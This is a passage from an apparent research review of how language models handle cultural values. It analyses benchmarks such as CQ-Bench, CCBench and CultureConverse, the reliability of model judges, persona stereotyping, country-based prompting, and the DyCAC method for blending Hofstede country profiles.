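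### An experiment to separate values from country labels

A better test would give the same dialogue model different sets of numbers and keep everything else constant. It would choose the numbers using the film's known country, so errors in the predicted scores could not affect the comparison.

| Numbers given to the model | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| None | How well the model does on dialogue alone |
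| The same six numbers for every film | Whether extra inputs help by themselves |
| Six random numbers for each country | Whether knowing the country helps |
| Published scores, shuffled among the countries | Whether realistic numbers help when they belong to the wrong country |
| Published scores of the correct country | Whether the values add anything |

In the shuffled condition, all German films might be paired with South Korea's scores in both training and testing. The scores would still identify the country perfectly but no longer describe its values. If the correct scores worked no better than the shuffled or random ones, the model would be using them only as labels. Researchers should repeat the shuffling many times. If the correct scores beat all of 20 random shuffles, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Each condition also needs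 several training runs because mBART's results were so erratic.

The correct scores could still give better results for the reason Fisch and colleagues found, which is that they place similar countries close together. It would help to run a further test that leaves a whole country out of training. Sweden is a good choice because its masculinity score is 5, while the other 12 countries range from 39 to 95. A model that had learned to recognise masculinity in dialogue should predict a score clearly below 39 for Swedish films, whereas a model that merely matched them to the most similar training country would never predict one below 39.

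In the other test, researchers would change one score at a time. For example, they could leave a German dialogue as it is, raise the power distance score from 35 to 80, and ask judges whether the replies became more deferential. If the jokes or place names changed instead, the model would not have learned what the score means.

All these tests should use a version of the dialogues with neutral placeholders for names, places, currencies and nationalities. This wouldn't remove the traces of translation, so researchers should also report how well a program can identify the country from grammar words alone. People from each country should judge the replies without knowing which numbers the model received. The analysis should treat each film, rather than each extract, as one data point, because eight films per country and genre are too few to support claims about small differences.

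### Later work with films and country profiles

Several later papers cite cuDialog, but none seems to have reused or extended its data. Dev and colleagues, for instance, list it only as an example of research on values.

*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026), a more recent film benchmark, avoids the labelling problem. It contains the complete subtitles of 1,012 films in six languages, along with each film's age ratings from ten countries. Nayeem and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to predict these ratings. Because every film has a rating from every country, recognising a German film doesn't reveal how Sweden or South Korea classified it, and a model has to judge the same story by ten different standards. They found that the models' errors followed different patterns from one national system to another. The ratings reflect what national institutions consider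 suitable for children, so they cover much less than Hofstede's dimensions, but unlike the six scores in cuDialog, they are judgements about the film itself.

Researchers still use Hofstede's scores as inputs to dialogue systems. In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine several countries' profiles and adjust the mixture as a conversation proceeds. Their main experiments test the effect of removing the profile, but not of replacing it with a wrong one.

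## Writing and simulating dialogues from value statements and personas

The labels in cuDialog give the country where a film was made, not the values its characters express. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the values first and having a language model write a conversation around them. They then know which values the conversation should express and can check whether another model recognises them. CQ-Bench tests whether a model recognises attitudes that characters only hint at. CCBench and CultureConverse test whether an assistant gives suitable advice to a simulated user who gradually reveals their circumstances.

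### Recovering attitudes from a story

For CQ-Bench (CQ stands for cultural intelligence), Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, took statements from the World Values Survey and GlobalOpinionQA, such as "Work is a duty towards society". For each story they drew five statements, gave each a random attitude, such as "agree" or "disagree", and picked a setting, such as a restaurant or an aeroplane. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 500 to 900 words of conversation among four or five characters, who all had to hold the five attitudes without stating them. Each story went through three checks:

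1. **Inclusion.** GPT-4o looked for each of the five attitudes. If one was missing, GPT-4o-mini added lines that expressed it.
2. **Consistency.** GPT-4o looked for characters who contradicted an assigned attitude and rewrote their lines. GPT-4o-mini couldn't do this because it tended to keep the character's original stance.
3. **Implicitness.** GPT-4o-mini looked for lines that merely restated a survey question and made them less direct. In one story, a character who had called the bribing of voters practically normal now mentions rumours that come with every election.

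GPT-4o then repeated the inclusion and consistency checks three times, and a majority vote decided which attitudes stayed in the answer key. The main set of 500 stories began with 2,500 assigned attitudes, of which 2,099 remained for one task and 1,665 for another. Liu and colleagues noticed that characters tended to reject assigned attitudes that conflict with prevailing norms, such as the view that children suffer if women go to work. The attitudes that GPT-4o-mini was least likely to voice are therefore probably under-represented in the answer key.

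People reviewed the checks on 50 stories. They agreed with 98.2 percent of the attitudes that GPT-4o had marked as present and 87.4 percent of those it had marked as consistent. These figures leave out the attitudes that GPT-4o rejected. Cohen's kappa includes the rejections and corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was only 0.3 for consistency. For presence, the paper reports 0.658 in one place and 0.904 in another.

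CQ-Bench has three tasks. In attitude detection, a model reads a story and a statement and chooses the characters' attitude toward the statement from a list. In value selection, the model is told how many of 15 combinations of statement and attitude are correct and has to pick them. A story has about four correct combinations on average, so random picks would be right about 28 percent of the time. In value extraction, the model lists up to ten values without being given options, and GPT-4o gives full, half or no credit for each value in the answer key.

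The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step. The first three columns are F1 scores and the last is the share of the key that a model recovered.

| | Attitude detection | Attitude detection, similar options merged | Value selection | Value extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.689 | – | 0.768 | – |
| o1 | 0.622 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.635 | 0.837 | 0.814 | 0.736 |
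| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.660 | 0.837 | 0.819 | 0.704 |
| o3-mini | 0.661 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.639 | 0.820 | 0.576 | 0.602 |

All these models are now old. The best of them matched people on value selection, but people did slightly better on attitude detection. However, the human figures come from only three people and 25 stories, which would contain about 83 attitude questions. A score of 0.689 on that many questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so people's lead over o1 could be chance. The three people's accuracy also differed a lot, with some close to 80 percent and others nearer 50.

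Most of the difficulty in attitude detection comes from telling degrees of opinion apart. Scores rose by 0.13 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues merged options such as "probably should" and "definitely should", though having fewer options also makes guessing easier. In a test on social values, o3-mini was right 91.1 percent of the time when it had to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Adding "neither agree nor disagree" as a wrong option lowered its accuracy to 81.1 percent, and adding stories in which that was the right answer lowered it to 70.0 percent. It is hard to write a character who hints at having no opinion, so some of these errors may be due to flaws in the stories.

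CQ-Bench measures how well a model infers opinions from indirect talk, a skill that is useful when a user's views differ from those of their compatriots. Because the characters' attitudes are random, a character called Raj is no more likely than one called Alice to consider work a duty, and a story can combine attitudes that rarely go together in any population. A model therefore can't score well by recognising a country, as it could in cuDialog, and a high score isn't evidence that it knows how people in India or Sweden think.

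Liu and colleagues also trained small models on o3-mini's reasoning about 500 of the stories. The models improved on political, social and religious values that were not in the training stories, but got slightly worse on ethical ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test stories, so the models may partly have learned how opinions are implied in GPT-4o-mini's writing.

### Health advice for people who follow some norms and reject others

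A model may recognise someone's values and still give them unsuitable advice. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues tested this in *CCBENCH* (July 2026), using health questions in English. They created ten personas for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. A Gemini model extracted norms and the values behind them from Mosaica, a collection of health profiles that culture experts compiled from interviews with communities. The researchers checked the results by hand.

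Each persona randomly accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each of its culture's values. Its position on a norm is the average over the values attached to that norm:

position = (sum of the persona's scores on the norm's values) / (number of those values)

The persona follows the norm if the average is above zero, avoids it if the average is below zero, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions is based on two values, respect for authority and a preference for politeness and harmony. A persona who accepts both values hesitates to ask, one who rejects both asks freely, and one who accepts only the first is neutral. The rule produces personas who keep some traditions and drop others, but it can't represent someone who stays quiet only out of respect for doctors.

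GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an assistant. Fifteen began with opening lines from real chatbot users and three with questions about health or daily life. The personas never name their background, although greetings such as "Namaste" and mentions of halal food were allowed. They mention practices directly, such as letting elders decide, but reveal communication norms only through how they write, for instance by repeating "yes" to show that they are listening.

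After these conversations, the persona asks one of 52 questions taken from online health forums. GPT-5.2 writes a checklist with one recommendation for each norm the persona follows or avoids, then marks which recommendations the reply meets. The table shows the percentage of recommendations met for norms the persona follows (the follow rate) and for norms the persona avoids (the avoid rate).

| Model | Follow rate, question only | Follow rate, with conversations | Follow rate, norms stated | Avoid rate, question only | Avoid rate, with conversations | Avoid rate, norms stated |
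|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |

The fifth model, Qwen-3.5-397B, often failed to answer when given extra context, so its low scores provide little evidence about culture. The paper's text lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models, but its tables have DeepSeek-R1 instead.

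GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3 percent before it knew anything about the persona, because ordinary Western-style advice already suits someone who rejects traditional norms. Varadarajan and colleagues describe the avoid rate as resistance to stereotypes, though they recognise this default. The gain over the question-only condition is therefore a better measure of adaptation than the rate itself. By that measure, the models barely used the conversations, which raised GPT-5.2's avoid rate by only 4.4 points and its follow rate by 3 points.

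Stating the persona's norms outright, instead of using the conversations, raised every follow rate but lowered the avoid rates of Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. This may be because these models tended to accommodate any listed norm, including those marked as rejected.

There is also reason to be cautious about the low follow rates. The average Chinese persona has a position on almost 16 norms, so a complete answer to one question about a rash would have to follow about 16 recommendations, and under the judging instructions most doubtful cases count as failures. Some norms, such as stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms ease or putting off a visit to the doctor, also conflict with good care. The human annotators defined competence as alignment with the persona's preference, which is not always what a responsible doctor would want.

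The judge is the weakest part of the study. On 50 replies, two human annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, the judge, agreed with one of them 64 percent of the time and with the other 62 percent. If two raters each said yes and no equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, so the judge's average agreement of 63 percent would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.26. These figures don't support Varadarajan and colleagues' description of the checklist as a robust proxy for human judgement. This level of agreement is enough to show that the models adapted little, since the gap between 6.5 and 51.7 percent is so large, but not to rank models a few points apart.

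### Simulated users with hidden constraints

In CCBench the earlier conversations are fixed before the test begins. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureConverse*, instead let the conversation develop in response to the assistant. Their benchmark, from August 2026, covers ten places: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. It divides their populations into 58 identities, such as Tamil Hindus in Singapore and Catholics in Vietnam. With three age groups and two genders, this makes 348 personas. The conversations run in English or in one of nine other languages. One test item works as follows:

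1. The program combines a persona with a template. Here, a young Chinese Christian woman in Singapore has to plan a dinner at home.
2. A model fills in the template with the help of Wikipedia passages and, in some scenarios, a list of 962 taboos. The guest becomes a client from Kelantan, a state in Malaysia, and the host has only a wok and a rice cooker.
3. A model divides the scenario into three to five stages, so that the user doesn't reveal everything at once.
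4. GPT-5 mini plays the user and writes short, casual messages. The assistant sees only the chat.
5. GPT-5 mini also acts as the judge. It receives the full chat together with hidden success criteria and taboos, and scores the assistant from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

In this example, the assistant should work out that a guest from Kelantan is probably Muslim, then suggest a menu without pork or alcohol and a starting time that allows for evening prayers.

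Tan and colleagues tested 18 models, each in 7,305 English conversations and the same number in the persona's own language. The average score over the three criteria was 3.73. GPT-5 mini scored highest with 4.28, followed by GPT-5.4 with 4.11 and GPT-5.4 mini with 4.01, while Mistral Small scored lowest with 3.25. GPT-5.4 was best at avoiding the hidden taboos and safety problems, doing so in 91.0 percent of conversations, compared with 87.7 percent for GPT-5 mini. Scenarios with a cultural trap lowered scores by only 0.04 to 0.08 points. GPT-5 mini's scores differed by up to 0.165 points between identities and were lower for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims.

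The three highest-scoring models were all from the same family as the judge, and the top scorer had also simulated the user. To check whether the judge was reliable, Tan and colleagues recruited 42 annotators from the regions concerned and collected three human ratings for each of 1,250 conversations.

| Comparison | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 87.5% | 0.727 |
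| GPT-5 mini and the average of three people | 90.1% | 0.581 |

Overall, GPT-5 mini rated about as well as one more annotator would have. It differed from the average of three people's ratings by 0.581, while two people differed from each other by 0.727, but these figures aren't directly comparable because an average of three ratings varies less than a single rating. If people's errors are independent and equally large, a difference of 0.727 between two people corresponds to 0.727 × √(4/3) / √2, or about 0.59, between one person and the average of three others, which is practically the same as GPT-5 mini's difference. GPT-5 mini did less well in Vietnam, where it differed from people's average by 0.604, while they differed from one another by only 0.451. It was also slightly more lenient than people on harmlessness, the score that covers taboos.

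This check can't settle whether the judge favours models from its own family. The 1,250 conversations came from a mode in which the assistant could see the hidden criteria, and GPT-5 mini appears to have been the assistant in all of them, so the annotators didn't compare its replies with those of Gemini or Claude. Tan and colleagues also tried ten other judges and 165 panels of three. Of the single judges, GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference from people, and the best panel, which included it, reduced the difference only to 0.540. But a judge can agree closely with people on one model's replies and still score that model too high relative to others. Having judges from other companies score all 18 models again would test this directly.

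### How the three tests differ

| | CQ-Bench | CCBench | CultureConverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the values | Survey statements with random attitudes | Community health profiles, with values accepted or rejected at random | Identity labels, Wikipedia and a list of taboos |
| Who writes the dialogue | GPT-4o-mini, with corrections by GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, except for the final reply | GPT-5 mini as the user and the tested model as the assistant |
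| Who judges | An answer key for two tasks, GPT-4o for the third | GPT-5.2 with a checklist | GPT-5 mini with hidden criteria |
| Does the tested model learn the country? | No country is involved | Only from cues | Only from cues, such as place names |

Only CQ-Bench takes its content from value surveys, and it is also the furthest from any real culture. CCBench and CultureConverse come closer to what users need, but they don't measure how many people hold the norms they use, so neither can show that an assistant's advice would suit most people in Nepal or Thailand.

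CQ-Bench also has the most objective scoring, since two of its tasks have a fixed answer key. GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories but had no obvious advantage from this, scoring 0.576 on value selection, well below o1. Open advice has no such key, so when a model judges it, the model's assumptions about a culture can affect the result.

### When stereotypes enter the persona, the text and the verdict

Models tend to generate personas that resemble the people who appear most often in their training data. *The Personality Trap* (2026) finds that synthetic populations are mostly young, educated, white and Western, with progressive political views. Using survey data doesn't automatically correct this. The personas in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) use variables from the World Values Survey, but the models matched countries to values and over-represented North America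 and Europe. Drawing values at random, as CQ-Bench and CCBench do, prevents a model from selecting the values it treats as typical, but the model can still write a "Nepali patient" in a clichéd way.

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study in Bangladesh, found that human answers were rated higher than model answers for every category of persona. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models given a nationality disproportionately associate certain emotions with it.

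The format of a persona also affects a model's answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. When GPT-5.1 received a list of traits such as age, education and occupation, its answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the real person's were in 80.8 percent of cases. The figure for people is about 50 percent. When GPT-5.1 received a conversation with the person instead, its figure fell to 32.4 percent.

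This seems to favour revealing a persona through conversation, as CCBench and CultureConverse do. But the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's also fell, from 0.613 to 0.539 with conversations about careers, so the answers became less stereotyped without becoming more accurate. Some pull towards the average is reasonable, because the average is often the best guess about someone when a model is given only their age and education. It is a problem when researchers want simulated users who differ as much as real ones.

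CultureConverse includes several rules against stereotypes. Its instructions say that a religious label doesn't imply strict observance, that Buddhists are not automatically vegetarian, and that secular personas have no religious restrictions. The program also varies the user's style with 48 types of opening and 40 types of reply. But other instructions introduce generalisations, such as telling the judge that people from Central Java communicate indirectly and that only the youngest generations in Southeast Asia discuss mental health. A middle-aged Javanese persona who spoke bluntly about depression could lose marks for realism, even though such people exist.

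The success criteria can also reward guessing. In the dinner scenario, an assistant that told the host to ask her client what he eats would miss several criteria, although asking is the safest way to find out. Under the instructions, at most one condition per stage can require the assistant to ask the user a question, because most assistants answer directly. Dev and colleagues, by contrast, want a model to ask when it doesn't know the user's surroundings.

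A hidden assumption in the grading criteria can override the details of a conversation. In one dialogue, a Christian user in Malaysian Borneo says that a neighbour brought tuak, a local rice wine, to a dinner and now expects a favour in return. The assistant suggests giving a jar of tuak back. GPT-5 mini gave this suggestion the lowest possible score for harmlessness because the hidden criteria warned against serving alcohol to Muslim guests. Asking about the neighbour's preferences would have been sensible, especially once the user mentioned mixed neighbours. But the neighbour had brought tuak to the dinner, so the gift was unlikely to cause serious offence.

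### Checking a judge against people

High agreement with people can hide such problems, particularly when researchers count scores within one point as agreement. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a Gemini judge was within one point of a human annotator 87.5 percent of the time on one criterion, but the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance, was only 0.112. The annotator had given almost every answer the lowest score, so the judge could come within a point without distinguishing good answers from bad. Tan and colleagues report agreement within one point, average differences and bias, none of which corrects for chance.

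Agreement between judges and human raters also varies by community. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with those of people from five African communities. For the Hausa stories, the correlations ran from 0.67 to 0.80, but for the AmaXhosa stories no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The Xichangana raters hardly agreed with one another, so there was no firm standard for a judge to match. An average over all five communities would have hidden these differences. *Jury Duty* (2026) raises the related objection that agreement with "humans" doesn't reveal whose judgement a model has learned to approximate.

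*CURE* (2025) examined 78 cases in which a judge and human raters differed strongly. Distinctions between subgroups of a culture caused 38 percent of these disagreements, and conflicts between norms caused 32 percent. In another 24 percent, the judge mistook length for logical consistency. Judges therefore seem least reliable on the variation within a culture that CCBench and CultureConverse are designed to capture. *JuICE* (2026) makes such errors easier to find by testing whether judges can identify the exact passages that people marked as culturally wrong, instead of comparing overall scores.

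*The Culture Within* (2026) offers a better example of validation. It used judges from two different families, Gemma and Qwen, and hid their verdicts and the tested model's name from the human annotators. Kappa was 0.72 for one judge and 0.73 for the other. Both judges were stricter than the annotators, rating about 49 percent of replies as aligned with the documented norm, compared with 59.0 percent for the annotators.

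The same separation could extend to the whole test, with one company's model writing the persona's messages and another's judging the replies. A single model's habits would then be less likely to affect every stage, though models from different companies can still share a stereotype. Researchers could look for shared stereotypes by giving the judge the same conversation with different identity labels. If a reply about tuak lost marks only when the label was "Malaysian", the judge would be relying on the label rather than on what the user said.

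People from the communities also need to do more than rate the finished dialogues. The annotators of *SEADialogues* (2025), a set of model-written conversations in eight Southeast Asian languages, likewise became involved after a model had written the text. Re³Culture's participants, by contrast, chose the situations and wrote the answers themselves. Tan and colleagues suggest a compromise for future versions of CultureConverse, in which community panels review the scenarios and people write a small set of dialogues that researchers can use to calibrate the realism scores.

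## Moving a model towards a culture with prompts, profiles and steering

Researchers can move a model's answers towards a culture without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can reword the prompt, for example by naming a country, as did Tao and colleagues, and Luther and Brown. They can also supply survey scores during a conversation, or adjust the model's internal calculations as it runs. They usually judge success by whether the answers come closer to survey results.

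A closer match between a model's answers and a country's survey answers can support three different claims. For the Japanese employee who asks how to disagree with a boss, the first is that the model can predict how people in Japan answer questions about hierarchy. The second is that, when told to play a Japanese person, it answers as people in Japan would, including in situations the survey left out. The third is that its advice works better in the employee's own office, which may be unusually frank. A model could predict the survey answers without being able to imitate the people, and could do both without giving this employee better advice.

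### Changing the language or naming the country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the two simplest methods in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They asked ten models 63 questions, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey, in 11 languages, each paired with one country. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. The detailed results are in the 2025 preprint of the same title.

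The prompts that specified no perspective had to be dropped because the models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 answered either "very important" or "not at all important", and explained the second answer by saying an AI doesn't need leisure. The remaining prompts told the models to answer either as a human or as a person from the country.

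For each question or dimension, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the models' results for the 11 countries with the human results.

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| National language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| National language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Switching the language changed the models' answers about as much as naming the country did, but mostly did not move them towards the survey results. On power distance, the average correlation with the survey results was −0.04 when only the language was switched and 0.62 when the prompt named the country in English.

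Translation may explain part of the difference. The survey's question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners in the German version and to sex outside marriage in the Arabic one. The wording of prompts in the national languages therefore changes with the country, while the wording of the English prompts stays the same. Liu and colleagues did find that combining language and country helped on average, but they measured how close a model came to each population, not whether it ordered the countries correctly.

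In a second analysis, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared whole profiles. For each country, they correlated the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with those of each population. The table shows some results for English prompts that named the country.

| Country the models were told to represent | Correlation with that country | Correlation with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.48 | 0.39 |
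| Japan | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.67 |

When the models answered as Chinese people, their profile was much closer to Germany's than to China's. In the table, they came closer to the named population than to Germans only for Egypt, and even then they were closer still to Iranians (0.67). Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe a bias towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. People in these four countries answer similarly, so this is probably one bias rather than four.

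The two analyses are compatible. A model can rate religion as more important for Iranians than for Germans, which raises the first kind of correlation, and still answer mostly like a German when answering as an Iranian. Its answers may also differ too little between countries. Across the countries, people's average views on whether abortion is justifiable had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.45. For the models' answers, it was only 0.18, even when the English prompt named the country.

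Some replies were caricatures, based on stereotypes that foreigners would recognise at once but few Dutch or Russian people would see themselves in. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

### Asking for a forecast instead of a role

Naming a country can mean several things, and the exact request matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. They used four prompts, each in the national language:

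- the question alone, with no country;
- "I am from Egypt", which describes the user;
- "Answer as if you are from Egypt", which assigns a role;
- "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?", which asks for a forecast.

Durmus and colleagues had asked for a forecast and Tao and colleagues for a role, so their studies tested different abilities.

Wedgwood and colleagues took each model's answer in English, with no country named, as its default. They then calculated

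directional alignment = distance from default to people − distance from new answer to people

Both distances run from 0 to 1. If the model's default answer is 0.34 from a population's answers and its answer with the prompt is 0.27 from them, directional alignment is +0.07. A negative value means the prompt moved the model away from the population.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role | Forecast |
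|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasts worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts made almost no difference. Forecasting reduced the average distance between GPT-5.4's answers and people's answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's slightly higher alignment is harder to interpret because it gave usable forecasts for only 79.0 percent of questions, compared with 96.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's missing forecasts were refusals in Arabic.

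Some of the remaining distance is not error, but a result of comparing a single answer with a whole population. The study has 21,008 answers, which works out to one for each combination of model, prompt, question and country. If a population splits evenly between yes and no, any single answer is 0.5 away from it. On an ordered scale, the answer with the smallest distance is the population's median. A prompt that asks for a forecast encourages such a typical answer, while a model that faithfully role-plays a member of the population would sometimes give a minority answer and score worse. Some of the advantage of forecasting may therefore come from the scoring.

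However, Dai and colleagues found a similar result with a different benchmark, CEDAR, which covers how people in different cultures respond emotionally to the same event. On items with pictures, Gemma 3 12B scored 29.99 without cultural instructions, 29.72 with first-person role-play and 33.35 with third-person role-play.

The models' forecasts were best where countries differ in well-known ways. For GPT-5.4, directional alignment was 0.187 on questions about religion and science. It was only 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's was negative for both countries. The models' default answers already resemble those of these populations, so there is less room for improvement and more accuracy to lose. Institutional trust was also difficult to forecast. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. It seems to reproduce the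 broad contrasts that people often write about better than the details of public opinion.

Models built for one language had no advantage. Jais, an Arabic model, had an average alignment of −0.022 when it forecast answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, compared with 0.114 for GPT-5.4. Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so this is not a fair test of whether local training helps.

The prompt "I am from Egypt" most resembles ordinary conversation, and it moved the answers less towards the survey results than the role and forecast prompts did. This isn't necessarily a fault, because an Egyptian who asks a chatbot about the role of religion in politics may not want to hear the majority opinion in Egypt. Wedgwood and colleagues don't treat high alignment with the survey as desirable in itself.

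### How one-sided training weakens prompting

A model that forecasts well but plays a role badly may have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examined how such failures can arise. In post-training, developers teach a model that has already learned from large amounts of text to prefer some responses over others.

Dierking and colleagues trained 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on the either-or questions that Wang and colleagues had written for Hofstede's dimensions. Each copy learned to favour one end of one dimension, for example the individualist option. At intervals during the training, Dierking and colleagues tested each copy on new questions in three ways. They let it choose freely, told it to answer according to one end of the dimension to measure whether it could follow a perspective,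 and asked it which option expressed that end to measure whether it could recognise one.

Without instructions, the copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all questions. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side, and their ability to recognise that side declined at a similar rate. The same losses appeared on work and family questions, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training. Other training methods had the same effects.

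By the end of training, Llama 3.1 scored close to zero on both following and recognising. A question counted only if the model succeeded for both ends of the dimension, so a model that always picks the trained option scores zero. The loss was less complete in free answers, where some copies of the model could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama copies on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90 percent, while the copies mostly kept their trained default. So little training is unlikely to have taught them the opposing values from scratch, so they probably still had the knowledge in some form. But the recognition and instruction prompts use very similar wording, and the models may just have relearned how to interpret it.

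The experiment shows that a model's default and its ability to take another perspective can change separately. A model with a strong Western default may still respond to cultural prompting, and developers can restore a model's ability to take other perspectives without making its default neutral. The experiment doesn't explain why Claude or Qwen gained little from being given a role, because commercial models learn from many kinds of examples at once.

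### Mixing country profiles during a conversation

A prompt that names one country suits people with a single, known background. Dai and colleagues built DyCAC for conversations in which the speaker's background is unknown or mixed. It gives a model a blend of Hofstede's country scores and updates the blend after every message:

1. A language model reads the latest message and notes facts, the speaker's state of mind and cultural cues such as directness.
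2. The model names the countries whose style of communication fits best, and the program looks up their six scores.
3. For each country, the model gives two ratings from 0 to 1. The prior is how plausible it is that the speaker comes from there. The compatibility is how natural the conversation would be for someone from there.
4. The program multiplies the two ratings and divides the result by the total for all the countries, so that the weights add up to 1. It drops countries with low weights and rescales the rest.
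5. The program averages the countries' scores using these weights.
6. The model also estimates the speaker's own style on the six dimensions, and the program blends this estimate with the average.
7. The program classes each final score as low (below 35), medium or high (above 65). Each level has its own instruction about tone. For high power distance, the model should respect rank and phrase demands as suggestions.

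In symbols, with λ as the share given to the observed style,

weight = (prior × compatibility) / (sum of prior × compatibility over all countries)

final profile = (1 − λ) × weighted average + λ × observed style

Suppose that only the United States and China remain as candidates. The ratings here are invented, but the country scores are Hofstede's.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.4 |
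| Compatibility | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Prior × compatibility | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Power distance | 40 | 80 |
| Individualism | 91 | 20 |

The weighted average is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 for power distance and 0.75 × 91 + 0.25 × 20 ≈ 73 for individualism. If the speaker's own style appears to score 20 for power distance and 50 for individualism, and λ is 0.4, the final scores are 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 and 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 50 ≈ 64. Both are medium, so the model receives instructions to be polite but not stiff and to balance personal benefit against the relationship. Without the observed style, individualism would have been high, and the model would have stressed personal choice.

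The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 could describe someone with a mixed background, or someone who is probably American but may be Chinese. The program averages the scores in both cases, but in the second case the average may suit neither an American nor a Chinese speaker. The model also bases the prior on cues from the same message that it rates for compatibility. If that message leads the prior and the compatibility rating to each favour one country by two to one, their product favours it by four to one, a stronger preference than the evidence justifies.

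The choice of country table also affects DyCAC, which uses the old one. With the revised score, a purely American profile would drop from high to medium individualism and trigger a different instruction.

### How much the country profiles contribute

Dai and colleagues tested DyCAC on SOTOPIA, in which models play two characters who pursue private goals in scenes such as a negotiation. GPT-4o graded the conversations on seven criteria, and the overall score is the average of the seven grades. DyCAC raised the overall score from 3.56 to 3.80 with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.67 to 3.82 with Gemma 4 26B.

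About 60 percent of Qwen's gain came from the scores for reaching the character's goal and obtaining new information. The scores closest to cultural tact hardly changed. The relationship score rose from 3.24 to 3.33, and the score for following social rules rose from −0.14 to −0.12. For Gemma, both of these scores fell slightly.

Dai and colleagues also removed parts of DyCAC one at a time. Besides the cultural part, the system has a memory module that records facts and infers the other character's beliefs, desires and intentions.

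| Version, with Qwen2.5-7B | Overall score | Relationship | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 3.56 | 3.24 | 7.39 |
| Full DyCAC | 3.80 | 3.33 | 7.93 |
| Without cultural profiles | 3.61 | 2.98 | 7.77 |
| Without memory | 3.65 | 3.23 | 7.58 |
| Without inferred mental states | 3.66 | 3.20 | 7.64 |
| Without the step that extracts cues | 3.64 | 3.16 | 7.74 |

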